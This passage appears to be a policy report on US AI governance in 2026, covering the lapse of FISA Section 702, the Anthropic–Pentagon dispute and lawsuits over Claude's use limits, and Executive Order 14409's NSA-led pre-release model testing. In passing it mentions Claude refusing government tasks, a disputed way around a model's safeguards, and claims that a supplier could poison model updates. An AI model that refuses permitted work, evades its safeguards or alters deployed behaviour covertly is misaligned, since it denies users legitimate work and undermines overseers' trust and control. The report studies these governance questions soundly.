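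The Justice Department's inspector general kept investigating, and in October 2025 put the FBI's compliance at 98.6% for the year to April. But the FBI's internal auditing office was short of staff and was being merged into another division, and the inspector general could not conclude that the FBI's problems were "entirely in the past". Auditing has therefore weakened inside the FBI as well as outside it, and AI would give the remaining auditors many more searches to check.

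### Congress and the lapse of Section 702

Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. President Trump wanted to extend it unchanged for 18 months, but Republicans who wanted stronger privacy protections helped defeat both that plan and a five-year extension. Congress passed a short extension to 30 April, after a scramble past midnight in the House that PBS's *Senate extends controversial surveillance program used by U.S. spy agencies* (2026) describes as chaotic.

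On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 to renew Section 702 for three years. Its bill provided for monthly reviews of the FBI's searches for Americans, approval of those searches by FBI lawyers, and criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the rules. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the bill's official summary lists no warrant requirement but includes an unrelated ban on a Federal Reserve digital currency. The next day Congress extended the law until 12 June to allow time for negotiation. The House approved this second extension by 261 votes to 111 (WYSU, 2026).

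The Senate refused to take up the House bill on 5 June, by 52 votes to 47. On 11 June the House rejected another short extension by 218 to 198. Democrats would not support it while Bill Pulte, a housing-finance official, was temporarily serving as Director of National Intelligence. Section 702 expired the next day. Because the law had an expiry date, Congress had leverage over who used the surveillance power as well as over its rules.

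Collection continued after the lapse. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that existing court approvals remain valid until they expire and that companies must still comply with them. The Brennan Center calculates that the current approval lasts until 17 March 2027. In November Clayton testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, but he argued for a quick renewal so that companies would not start refusing to cooperate.

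What happens after March is less clear. The Congressional Research Service expects the government to need an individual court order for most targets, based on evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Goitein argues that if the government applied for new approvals, the old ones would stay in force until the court ruled. Senior Republican senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley urged the administration to draft an executive order authorising surveillance if it needed one to fill the gap. Letting a surveillance law expire could therefore increase presidential control, if the president replaced it with his own rules.

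Supporters of Section 702 want to renew it before Democrats take control of Congress in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, expects a "very different" law if Congress waits. Himes calls the programme the most rigorously overseen in American intelligence. Attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill would probably prevent a separate vote on warrants, and members who wanted one would have to vote against the whole bill.

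Several bills would tighten the rules on government access to Americans' data. The Senate bill S. 3893 would require a warrant to search for Americans in Section 702 data and narrow the range of companies that must help collect it. H.R. 8470, from Kentucky Republican Thomas Massie, would require probable cause before federal law enforcement could access Americans' private digital data. It had been in committee since April, according to Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?*. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which covers government purchases of data, passed the House 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it.

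In a November letter, 27 groups warned congressional leaders that AI was making it "cheaper and easier than ever" to analyse Americans' data, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. The groups asked for a warrant requirement and an end to data purchases that bypass it. Those changes would reduce what a model could lawfully find or read about Americans, but they wouldn't directly regulate how a model analyses data an agency already holds. A warrant rule would protect people from AI analysis only if the law counted a model's unprompted summary of an American's messages as a search for that person.

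In mid-November negotiators had not decided whether the defence bill would include Section 702. They were still working on the bill in early December, and party leaders were considering combining it with a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. Government funding was due to run out on 11 December.

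## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that sells AI to the government can contractually forbid uses that the law allows. Anthropic did this with the Pentagon, which did not object at first. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop its limits, and Anthropic kept two of them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding meant for suppliers that might sabotage American systems on behalf of a hostile power.

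### The contracts of 2025

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in November 2024, through the data company Palantir. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed staff to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI won awards with the same ceiling that summer.

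The two prohibitions were only contract terms. Anthropic couldn't see what Pentagon staff typed into Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use. It had to rely on the Pentagon to comply or on somebody to report a breach. Such terms are weak protection against an official who wants to ignore them, although they give a reluctant subordinate a written reason to refuse.

### The two demands

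The disagreement began over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses", with no other restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. In February he described the demand as "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose".

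Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions. In a public statement on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it had kept two, on mass domestic surveillance and on fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person involved. He objected to the weapons because he thought current models were too unreliable for that use. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI changes what a government can do to Americans "in ways that existing law was not written to address". It also feared that Claude might collect more information about people than the user intended.

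Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later told the court that Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions, but only if officials called the company in real time to get them. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in military decisions. The calls were still the Pentagon's best factual complaint, since few commanders would accept phoning a supplier during an operation.

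Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or possibly use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. These threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the government needed it.

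Amodei answered that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on Truth Social and directed every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". He gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase out the technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful. About an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He announced the designation and said no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

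### What the designation barred

Hegseth relied on two statutes. Congress passed the older one, section 3252 of Title 10, when it was worried that global supply chains exposed the Pentagon's networks to attack. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national-security computer systems because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements. According to Judge Lin's March ruling, nobody had applied the designation to an American company before (*Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, 2026, reposted by a reader).

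The second statute, section 4713 of Title 41, comes from a 2018 law on federal purchasing. It covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product and doesn't mention an adversary, which made it easier to use against a domestic company.

In court, the government described a much narrower ban than Hegseth had announced. Its lawyer said the section 3252 designation kept Anthropic out of national-security systems, as a contractor or a subcontractor. The lawyer said a defence contractor could still use Claude for unrelated business, and could even use Anthropic's coding tool under an ordinary licence to write software for a national-security system. The lawyer conceded that Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic had "absolutely no legal effect at all". When the judge asked why Hegseth had posted it, the lawyer replied, "I don't know".

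By then the posts had already hurt Anthropic's business. More than 100 business customers had contacted the company with doubts about working with it, and one partner had switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Civilian agencies had also acted quickly. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise Claude, and offices in the Commerce Department removed the company's products. None of these agencies had its own contract dispute with Anthropic. Their conduct supports the reply that an agency's civilian status does little to protect a company from a president who wants to punish it.

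### Two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because companies can challenge orders under the 2018 law only in the federal appeals court in Washington.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
| First ruling | Suspended the designation, 26 March | Left it in force, 8 April |
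| Main ruling | Struck it down, 27 August | Upheld it 2–1, 25 September |

In San Francisco, Anthropic argued that the government had punished it for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it due process under the Fifth. It also claimed that the designation broke the rules for agency decisions and that the president had exceeded his powers.

Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, suspending the designation, Hegseth's announcement and the president's ban while the case continued. She stressed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude at any time. But Anthropic's two prohibitions had applied throughout the Pentagon's use of Claude Gov, while officials praised the company and expanded its role. Officials set out to punish Anthropic only after it made the disagreement public, which Lin called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". In his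 memo justifying the designation, Michael had complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also thought that section 3252 concerned covert sabotage, which did not include openly insisting on a contract term.

The government appealed but didn't seek an emergency stay, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court ruled. On 27 August Lin decided most of the remaining claims in Anthropic's favour, though she rejected the claim that the president had exceeded his powers. The injunction became permanent, but the Pentagon could still choose another supplier by lawful means, as MeriTalk reported.

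The Pentagon's records made its case look worse. Its entire rationale was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the result. In March, Michael had warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic produced evidence that it couldn't access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, government lawyers argued instead that the company might poison a future update, although the Pentagon tests each new version before using it.

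Lin also relied on an email that Michael sent Amodei the day after Hegseth signed the designation, in which he said they were "very close here" on a new contract. The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic could secretly alter the model whatever the contract said. Their argument ruled out one possible explanation for the email, that Michael believed a signed contract would remove the danger.

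The Washington court was more deferential. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges refused to suspend the second designation after weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control of how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. The United States was then fighting Iran. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer argued at the May hearing that the Pentagon could simply not buy a model that didn't meet its needs.

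In September two of the three judges upheld the designation, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates that changed it. They rejected the argument that Hegseth had to find malice. They also cited tasks that Claude had supposedly refused, even though Anthropic had since resolved the problem. One case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version. The majority also dismissed the free-speech and due-process claims.

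The majority may have read "any person" correctly, but its reasoning about updates applies to every company that trains a model. If the ability to change a product is enough to make a supplier a risk, the secretary can choose which supplier to call one. Anthropic wrote in its request for a rehearing that the rule "confers virtually unchecked power on the Secretary", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in the case, makes a similar complaint on behalf of technology companies in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

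On 18 November the administration asked the full court to deny the rehearing, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The rehearing request was still pending in late November.

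Anthropic remains shut out of Pentagon contracts, and contractors can't use Claude in their Pentagon work, though other agencies may use it. MeriTalk described the same split in the spring. The government has continued to want the technology. The military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, and the NSA reportedly began using Mythos in April. A six-month phase-out can explain some continued use of Claude, but not why the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, would start using a new model from a supplier that the Pentagon considered a threat.

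### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified systems on the night of Hegseth's post. The excerpt it published the next day let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". It also barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but tied that limit to existing authorities, including the Fourth Amendment, FISA and Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government contracting law at George Washington University, read the excerpt as giving OpenAI no separate right to prohibit lawful uses, the right Anthropic had wanted.

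After public criticism, OpenAI announced stronger wording on 2 March. Under the new wording, consistent with applicable laws, its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon also agreed that this ruled out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal information. The inclusion of commercial data matters most because agencies can generally buy it without a warrant, so a plain reading of the clause forbids something the law permits.

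Lawyers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", because intelligence agencies already describe their collection of Americans' messages under Section 702 as incidental to the surveillance of foreigners. An analyst who had the model summarise a foreign target's mail could say that nobody had intended to watch the Americans in it. Because the clause opens by referring to applicable laws, a Pentagon lawyer could also argue that it adds nothing to them. The wording supports both the strict and the loose reading, and the Pentagon's reading will usually prevail if nobody outside the Pentagon can see how staff use the model.

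OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Pentagon had also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service under this agreement without a further modification to the contract. This is the clearest of the limits because it depends on who the user is, not on what the user intends. But OpenAI and the Pentagon could remove it in a later modification without asking anyone else.

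OpenAI said it had technical protections too. Its models would run only in the cloud, with safety systems that the company controlled, and employees with security clearances would stay involved. If these protections work as described, OpenAI would know more about how its models are used than Anthropic did with Claude Gov. Amodei, a competitor who had just lost the business, called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that The Information later published.

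Other suppliers accepted the Pentagon's standard. According to press reports, xAI agreed to it for classified work in February. In April The Information reported that Google's agreement allowed "any lawful government purpose". The agreement stated that the system was not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with companies including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia to put AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use".

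Anthropic's refusal did little to limit what the Pentagon could do, because the Pentagon had a replacement within hours. Competition among developers protects the public from a single dominant one, but it also makes it easier for the government to find a supplier with looser terms. Still, the public dispute gave OpenAI more reason to ask for the March wording.

### Who decides what is lawful

The Pentagon has a serious argument. Voters elect the president, who appoints the defence secretary, and Congress writes the laws that bind them both, but nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier could forbid lawful uses, soldiers might discover during a battle that their software followed different rules from their allies' software. A company could also add new limits later because its owners disliked a particular war. In Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a Trump-aligned think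 tank that backed the Pentagon in court argues that a supplier which keeps control over lawful military uses leaves commanders uncertain about tools they depend on. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief, not a technology company.

Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces a more practical argument that Michael made on CNBC in November. He said that Anthropic's terms forbade weapons development and battlefield management, and asked, "who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" These complaints go beyond the two limits in dispute in February. If Anthropic's terms for contractors are that broad, the Pentagon has a stronger reason to avoid its products, but it can do that by buying from another company.

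The Pentagon also denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. A contractual ban on something illegal wouldn't stop the Pentagon from doing anything lawful, but a careful buyer may still refuse a redundant clause because it gives the supplier a new way to accuse the buyer of breach.

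American law has no general offence called "mass surveillance". If an agency bought records about a whole city and had a model analyse them, most people would call it mass surveillance, but "all lawful purposes" would probably allow it. Parnell's statement is true of warrantless wiretapping of Americans inside the United States, but much less certain for purchased data.

In a leaked memo, Amodei wrote that, near the end of negotiations, the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data", which he said described exactly the use that most worried the company. This is one side's account, from an angry message. If it is accurate, it suggests that the negotiators understood they were arguing over a use that was not already illegal.

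The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons permits them but requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and senior review of some systems. The Pentagon can revise that directive, and a president can rewrite Executive Order 12333. So when a contract permits any lawful use, the executive branch can widen some of those permissions without asking Congress or the supplier. OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, which would prevent this if the full text is as clear as the company claims.

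The Pentagon is right that a private company is poorly suited to decide how a democracy may watch its citizens. Anthropic's limits applied to only one product and depended on the convictions of the company's management. But elected officials can settle the matter only if Congress has addressed it, and it mostly hasn't done so for purchased data.

Some senators have tried to set limits by statute. In March 2026 Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat who once worked for the CIA, introduced the AI Guardrails Act. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or launch nuclear weapons, and from letting autonomous weapons kill without human authorisation. Senator Adam Schiff said that month that he was also preparing legislation based on Anthropic's two limits. A statute would cover every supplier, as well as older and freely available models that no company controls.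 It would also answer the complaint that unelected executives are setting the limits, since Congress would set them instead. But the drafters would have to define mass surveillance precisely, or Pentagon lawyers would be left to interpret the term, as they are with a contract.

### A buyer that also judges the product

Nobody in the Pentagon enforced its internal safeguards in the dispute with Anthropic. Michael negotiated the contract for the Pentagon and then, in a written assessment, called Anthropic a threat. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from a different official, the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said that reorganisations had moved the job to his office, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the rule had changed. Congress also required Hegseth to decide that no less intrusive measure would work, but no alternatives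 he considered appear in the records.

If the Pentagon also evaluated Anthropic's models, it could threaten the company with more than the loss of a contract. It could find that the company's next model needed special handling, delay partners' access to it, or give a competitor an easier review. It might never have to make the threat, because a supplier negotiating over surveillance terms would already know that the Pentagon would be testing its next product.

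Anthropic could afford to resist. It raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, and the injunction had protected much of its other government business. The case also shows that the Pentagon's leverage has limits. But a smaller supplier that depended on defence work might not survive two lawsuits, and would probably sign.

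Courts were the main check, and they worked partly because the evidence was public. Apart from one commercial report, the Pentagon filed everything openly in the San Francisco case, so Anthropic's engineers could explain why the claims about shutting off Claude were wrong. Lin said the engineers could have cleared up the misunderstandings before the designation if anybody had asked. A classified test result would have been much harder for them to answer. Section 3252 already lets the secretary limit what he discloses, and judges who deferred to a four-page memo would probably defer even more to a secret evaluation by the government's leading experts.

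A civilian lead overseer would not have prevented the designation, because Hegseth's power came from purchasing law, not from testing models. It also would not have stopped the president's ban or the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June. A civilian tester could have offered a second opinion on the central technical question of whether a supplier can alter a model running on the Pentagon's own machines. That opinion would have helped a judge only if the tester had been free to publish it while its own department was removing Claude from its computers.

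## How Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA the power to designate models

In April 2026, while Anthropic was in court against the Pentagon, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that pushed the administration towards testing AI before release. The model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) explains that Anthropic kept the model from the public and shared a preview with 150 organisations important to network defence, hoping they would fix the flaws before criminals or foreign states found them.

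Uren reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed about 270 bugs it had found with the help of Mythos Preview and other models. Mozilla gave much of the credit to the software it had built to direct the models and filter out false alarms, and it had good results with an older Anthropic model too. This complicates any official test of hacking ability, because the same model will appear more dangerous when the tester has better tools.

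### The contest over who should test

CAISI was then the government's main tester of AI models. In May the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, proposed a new evaluation centre in the office of the Director of National Intelligence, and Commerce Department officials resisted. One insider called the argument a "knife fight" (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*).

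Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it "would be insane" not to make sure that the NSA had the most capable hacking tools, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). This is hard to dispute, since the NSA protects military networks and needs to know what a new model can do to them before an enemy has something similar. But Himes was talking about access, which an agency can have without deciding which models need scrutiny. He also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role.

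Supporters of a Commerce lead pointed out that CAISI was already testing models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had allowed this since 2024, and other leading developers had just agreed to it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, endorsed a suggestion from the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that companies give CAISI any model with materially new abilities a few weeks before release, which would need no new law. The institute also warned that a regulatory choke point would become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it. That risk applies to civilian oversight as much as to military oversight.

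The White House had considered a much tougher order. One early draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware, and a later one asked for access 90 days before release. Hours before a planned signing ceremony in May, President Trump refused to sign the 90-day version, telling reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. His AI adviser, David Sacks, who had reportedly led the opposition, called the change to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases. The objections do not seem to have been about the NSA's role. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI* (2026) had already reported in May, citing unnamed people familiar with the plans, that the agency might handle classified testing.

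### What Section 3 provides

Trump signed the order on 2 June. Section 3 gave three agencies 60 days to design a testing process and a voluntary framework for developers. Two of the three, the Treasury and CISA, are civilian. They and the NSA must consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, but the order doesn't mention CAISI. The text published by the White House divides the decisions as follows:

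| Step | Who decides | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the benchmark and framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | National cyber director, president's science adviser, NIST |
| Determining what counts as a covered frontier model | NSA director | National cyber director, science adviser, CISA director, other Pentagon officials |
| Giving the government early access | The developer | Nobody |
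| Choosing trusted partners | The developer and "the Federal Government" | Nobody named |

Clause (a) calls for a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how well a model can hack. The agencies must also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The next sentence gives the NSA its power: "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". The director must consult CISA but need not consult the Treasury or Commerce.

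Read strictly, "such a determination" refers to the threshold, not to any particular model. The usual reading is broader. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, takes the phrase to mean that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Clause (b)(i) lets a developer ask "the Federal Government" whether its model qualifies but names no agency, so a later administration could perhaps let another agency answer without rewriting the order.

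A developer cannot refuse the designation. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, complained that a company can decline the programme but "can't decline the label". The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might not learn its result. The label imposes no legal duty by itself, but a company that keeps selling a model after the NSA has called it dangerous would take a political risk.

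Under clause (b)(ii), developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". Those partners may get the model well before the public does. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to selected partners 13 days before its general release that summer. If the government had received it a full 30 days before them, officials would have had it 43 days before the public. For a model like Mythos Preview, which never had a general release, the government's lead over the public would have no fixed end.

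The same clause makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, security, intellectual property, nondisclosure and "use". The requirement on use could be the most important protection in the order, because a developer might insist on an agreement that officials only test the model, but the order doesn't define "use". Section 3 doesn't prohibit the NSA from using a model in its own operations during the 30 days, or require it to give up its copy afterwards. A company would have to negotiate these limits, as Anthropic tried to do with the Pentagon.

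Section 3 also does not require reporting to Congress. Another law requires the president to keep the intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, but it is unclear whether testing an American company's product counts as one, a question the order could have settled in one sentence.

Clause (b)(iii) lets the government help developers choose the trusted partners that get a covered model early, with the stated aim of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure. Elsewhere the order calls for CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These organisations badly need the help, but the order doesn't specify how officials should choose between one bank and another.

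Clause (c) says that nothing in Section 3 authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Just Security, a legal publication, notes that the administration couldn't lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without a statute authorising it. The clause covers only Section 3, so it doesn't restrict other powers the government can use against a developer.

### The first government-approved customer lists

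The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order. On 12 June it applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the version for general use, which forced the company to withdraw both. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, the government cited national security, and the two sides disagreed over a possible way around the model's safeguards.

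On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners that the government approved. The government had never asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and first released the model to about 20 organisations, which it didn't name. The same day, officials let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July.

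Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. OpenAI had no legal duty to agree, but the government had just taken a competitor's products off the market. Critics on the right and left said the arrangement amounted to a licence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that events had confirmed an earlier warning that the order would create involuntary preapproval, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in August.

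The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy made the requests to OpenAI, and the Commerce Department imposed the export controls. The NSA's new power to designate models played no publicly known part in either. The clearest example of government control over releases was therefore not led by a security agency.

### The August framework

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework was complete but wouldn't describe its contents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Although the benchmark and the threshold are classified, the framework is not. The official said its unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to The Next Web.

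The next day officials went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Most of what the public knows about it comes from people who described those meetings to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. Officials encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release. Several officials from across the administration would conduct the review, so the NSA would not control everything that followed a designation.

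During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. An inspector general could later use these logs to check whether officials had done more than test the model. The framework would also limit employees' access, which Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes to mean access by the developer's own employees. Such a limit has a good safety rationale, since a company can cause harm with a model it hasn't released. But if Nolan is right, for up to a month officials could use a model more freely than the people who built it. That would be much closer to exclusive access than anything in the order's text.

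The framework leaves out open-weight models, whose underlying numbers anyone can download and modify, and states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) noted that Cairncross promoted American open models abroad on the day that companies learned of the exclusion. The exemption spares smaller developers a review, but some of them told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. The exemption also covers the Chinese models that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, although a voluntary American programme would probably never have reached them.

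Open-weight models raise the least concern about executive power, because Congress, journalists and foreign governments can obtain them on the same day as the NSA. The NSA's privileged access is to closed models, which the framework does cover.

Officials haven't said who the trusted partners are. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) still listed sharing with other governments as an unanswered question. Britain's AI Security Institute tested both Mythos 5 and a GPT-5.6 model in July. If the framework kept such testers out until release, the NSA's assessment would lose one of the few expert comparisons that doesn't depend on the American president.

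There is little public evidence of participation. Google said in July that it had given the government early access to a cybersecurity model, before the framework was finished. In late August the NSA's deputy director declined to name any participants. The clearest case is OpenAI's Astra, which the company had rated "critical" for cyber risk. On 2 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the government's voluntary review of the model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He said this just before the release, when OpenAI had good reason to be polite about its reviewers.

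By early December, no model, including Astra, was publicly known to be a covered frontier model, and the framework had not been published. The NSA and the companies were cooperating in other ways. On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The agencies had assessed the discoveries with the companies and saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). The statement didn't identify the affected systems.

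Officials met several developers the next day about a separate voluntary accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by the end of January. The auditors will examine the companies, so they won't reveal what the NSA does with a model.

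### Criticisms of the order and the replies

Hickok compares the order with the rules for approving drugs and testing car safety, where the government publishes at least some of its criteria and courts or outside experts can later examine its records. Supporters can answer that the comparison is flawed because nobody is trying to defeat a crash test. Publishing the benchmark would help adversaries, as Hickok accepts, and a developer could use it to train a model to score just below the threshold.

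This is a good defence of secret test questions, but it doesn't justify hiding the number of designations, the length of each review or the rules for choosing partners. The December statement on cryptography shows that the NSA can publish a conclusion about a sensitive subject without revealing the details. The White House withheld a framework that it admitted was unclassified, and it could have done the same with a framework from Commerce. Putting the NSA in charge makes secrecy more likely, but it was the president's staff who chose to withhold this framework.

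Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that a government role in choosing early users could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic's experience makes this easy to believe. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly giving the Republican National Committee a new model before an election while denying it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but no published rule would prevent or reveal it.

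Moving the work to a civilian agency such as the Commerce Department wouldn't remove this danger, because the problem is the lack of criteria, which would be just as serious there. The order lets the government in general choose partners, and civilian and White House officials controlled the limited releases in June.

Making the programme voluntary answers only part of the criticism. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that a voluntary programme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or if the review was too short to find the risks. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market group, thinks the arrangement will be more arbitrary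 and burdensome than the Biden administration's. The programme could both leave gaps and burden companies, because a company that doesn't care about the government's goodwill can ignore it, while one that needs export permission or federal contracts may feel it has no choice. Only Congress can replace this uneven pressure with a duty that applies equally to all companies.

Supporters also say that the NSA's role is limited to cyber risk, which it understands better than any civilian agency, and the order's text supports them. But if the leaks are accurate, the framework's definition refers to national-security risks more broadly, and no outsider can check how broadly. Hickok has the opposite complaint, that focusing on hacking leaves out privacy and civil liberties. A civilian lead might have chosen a wider scope, since CAISI's work was never only about hacking.

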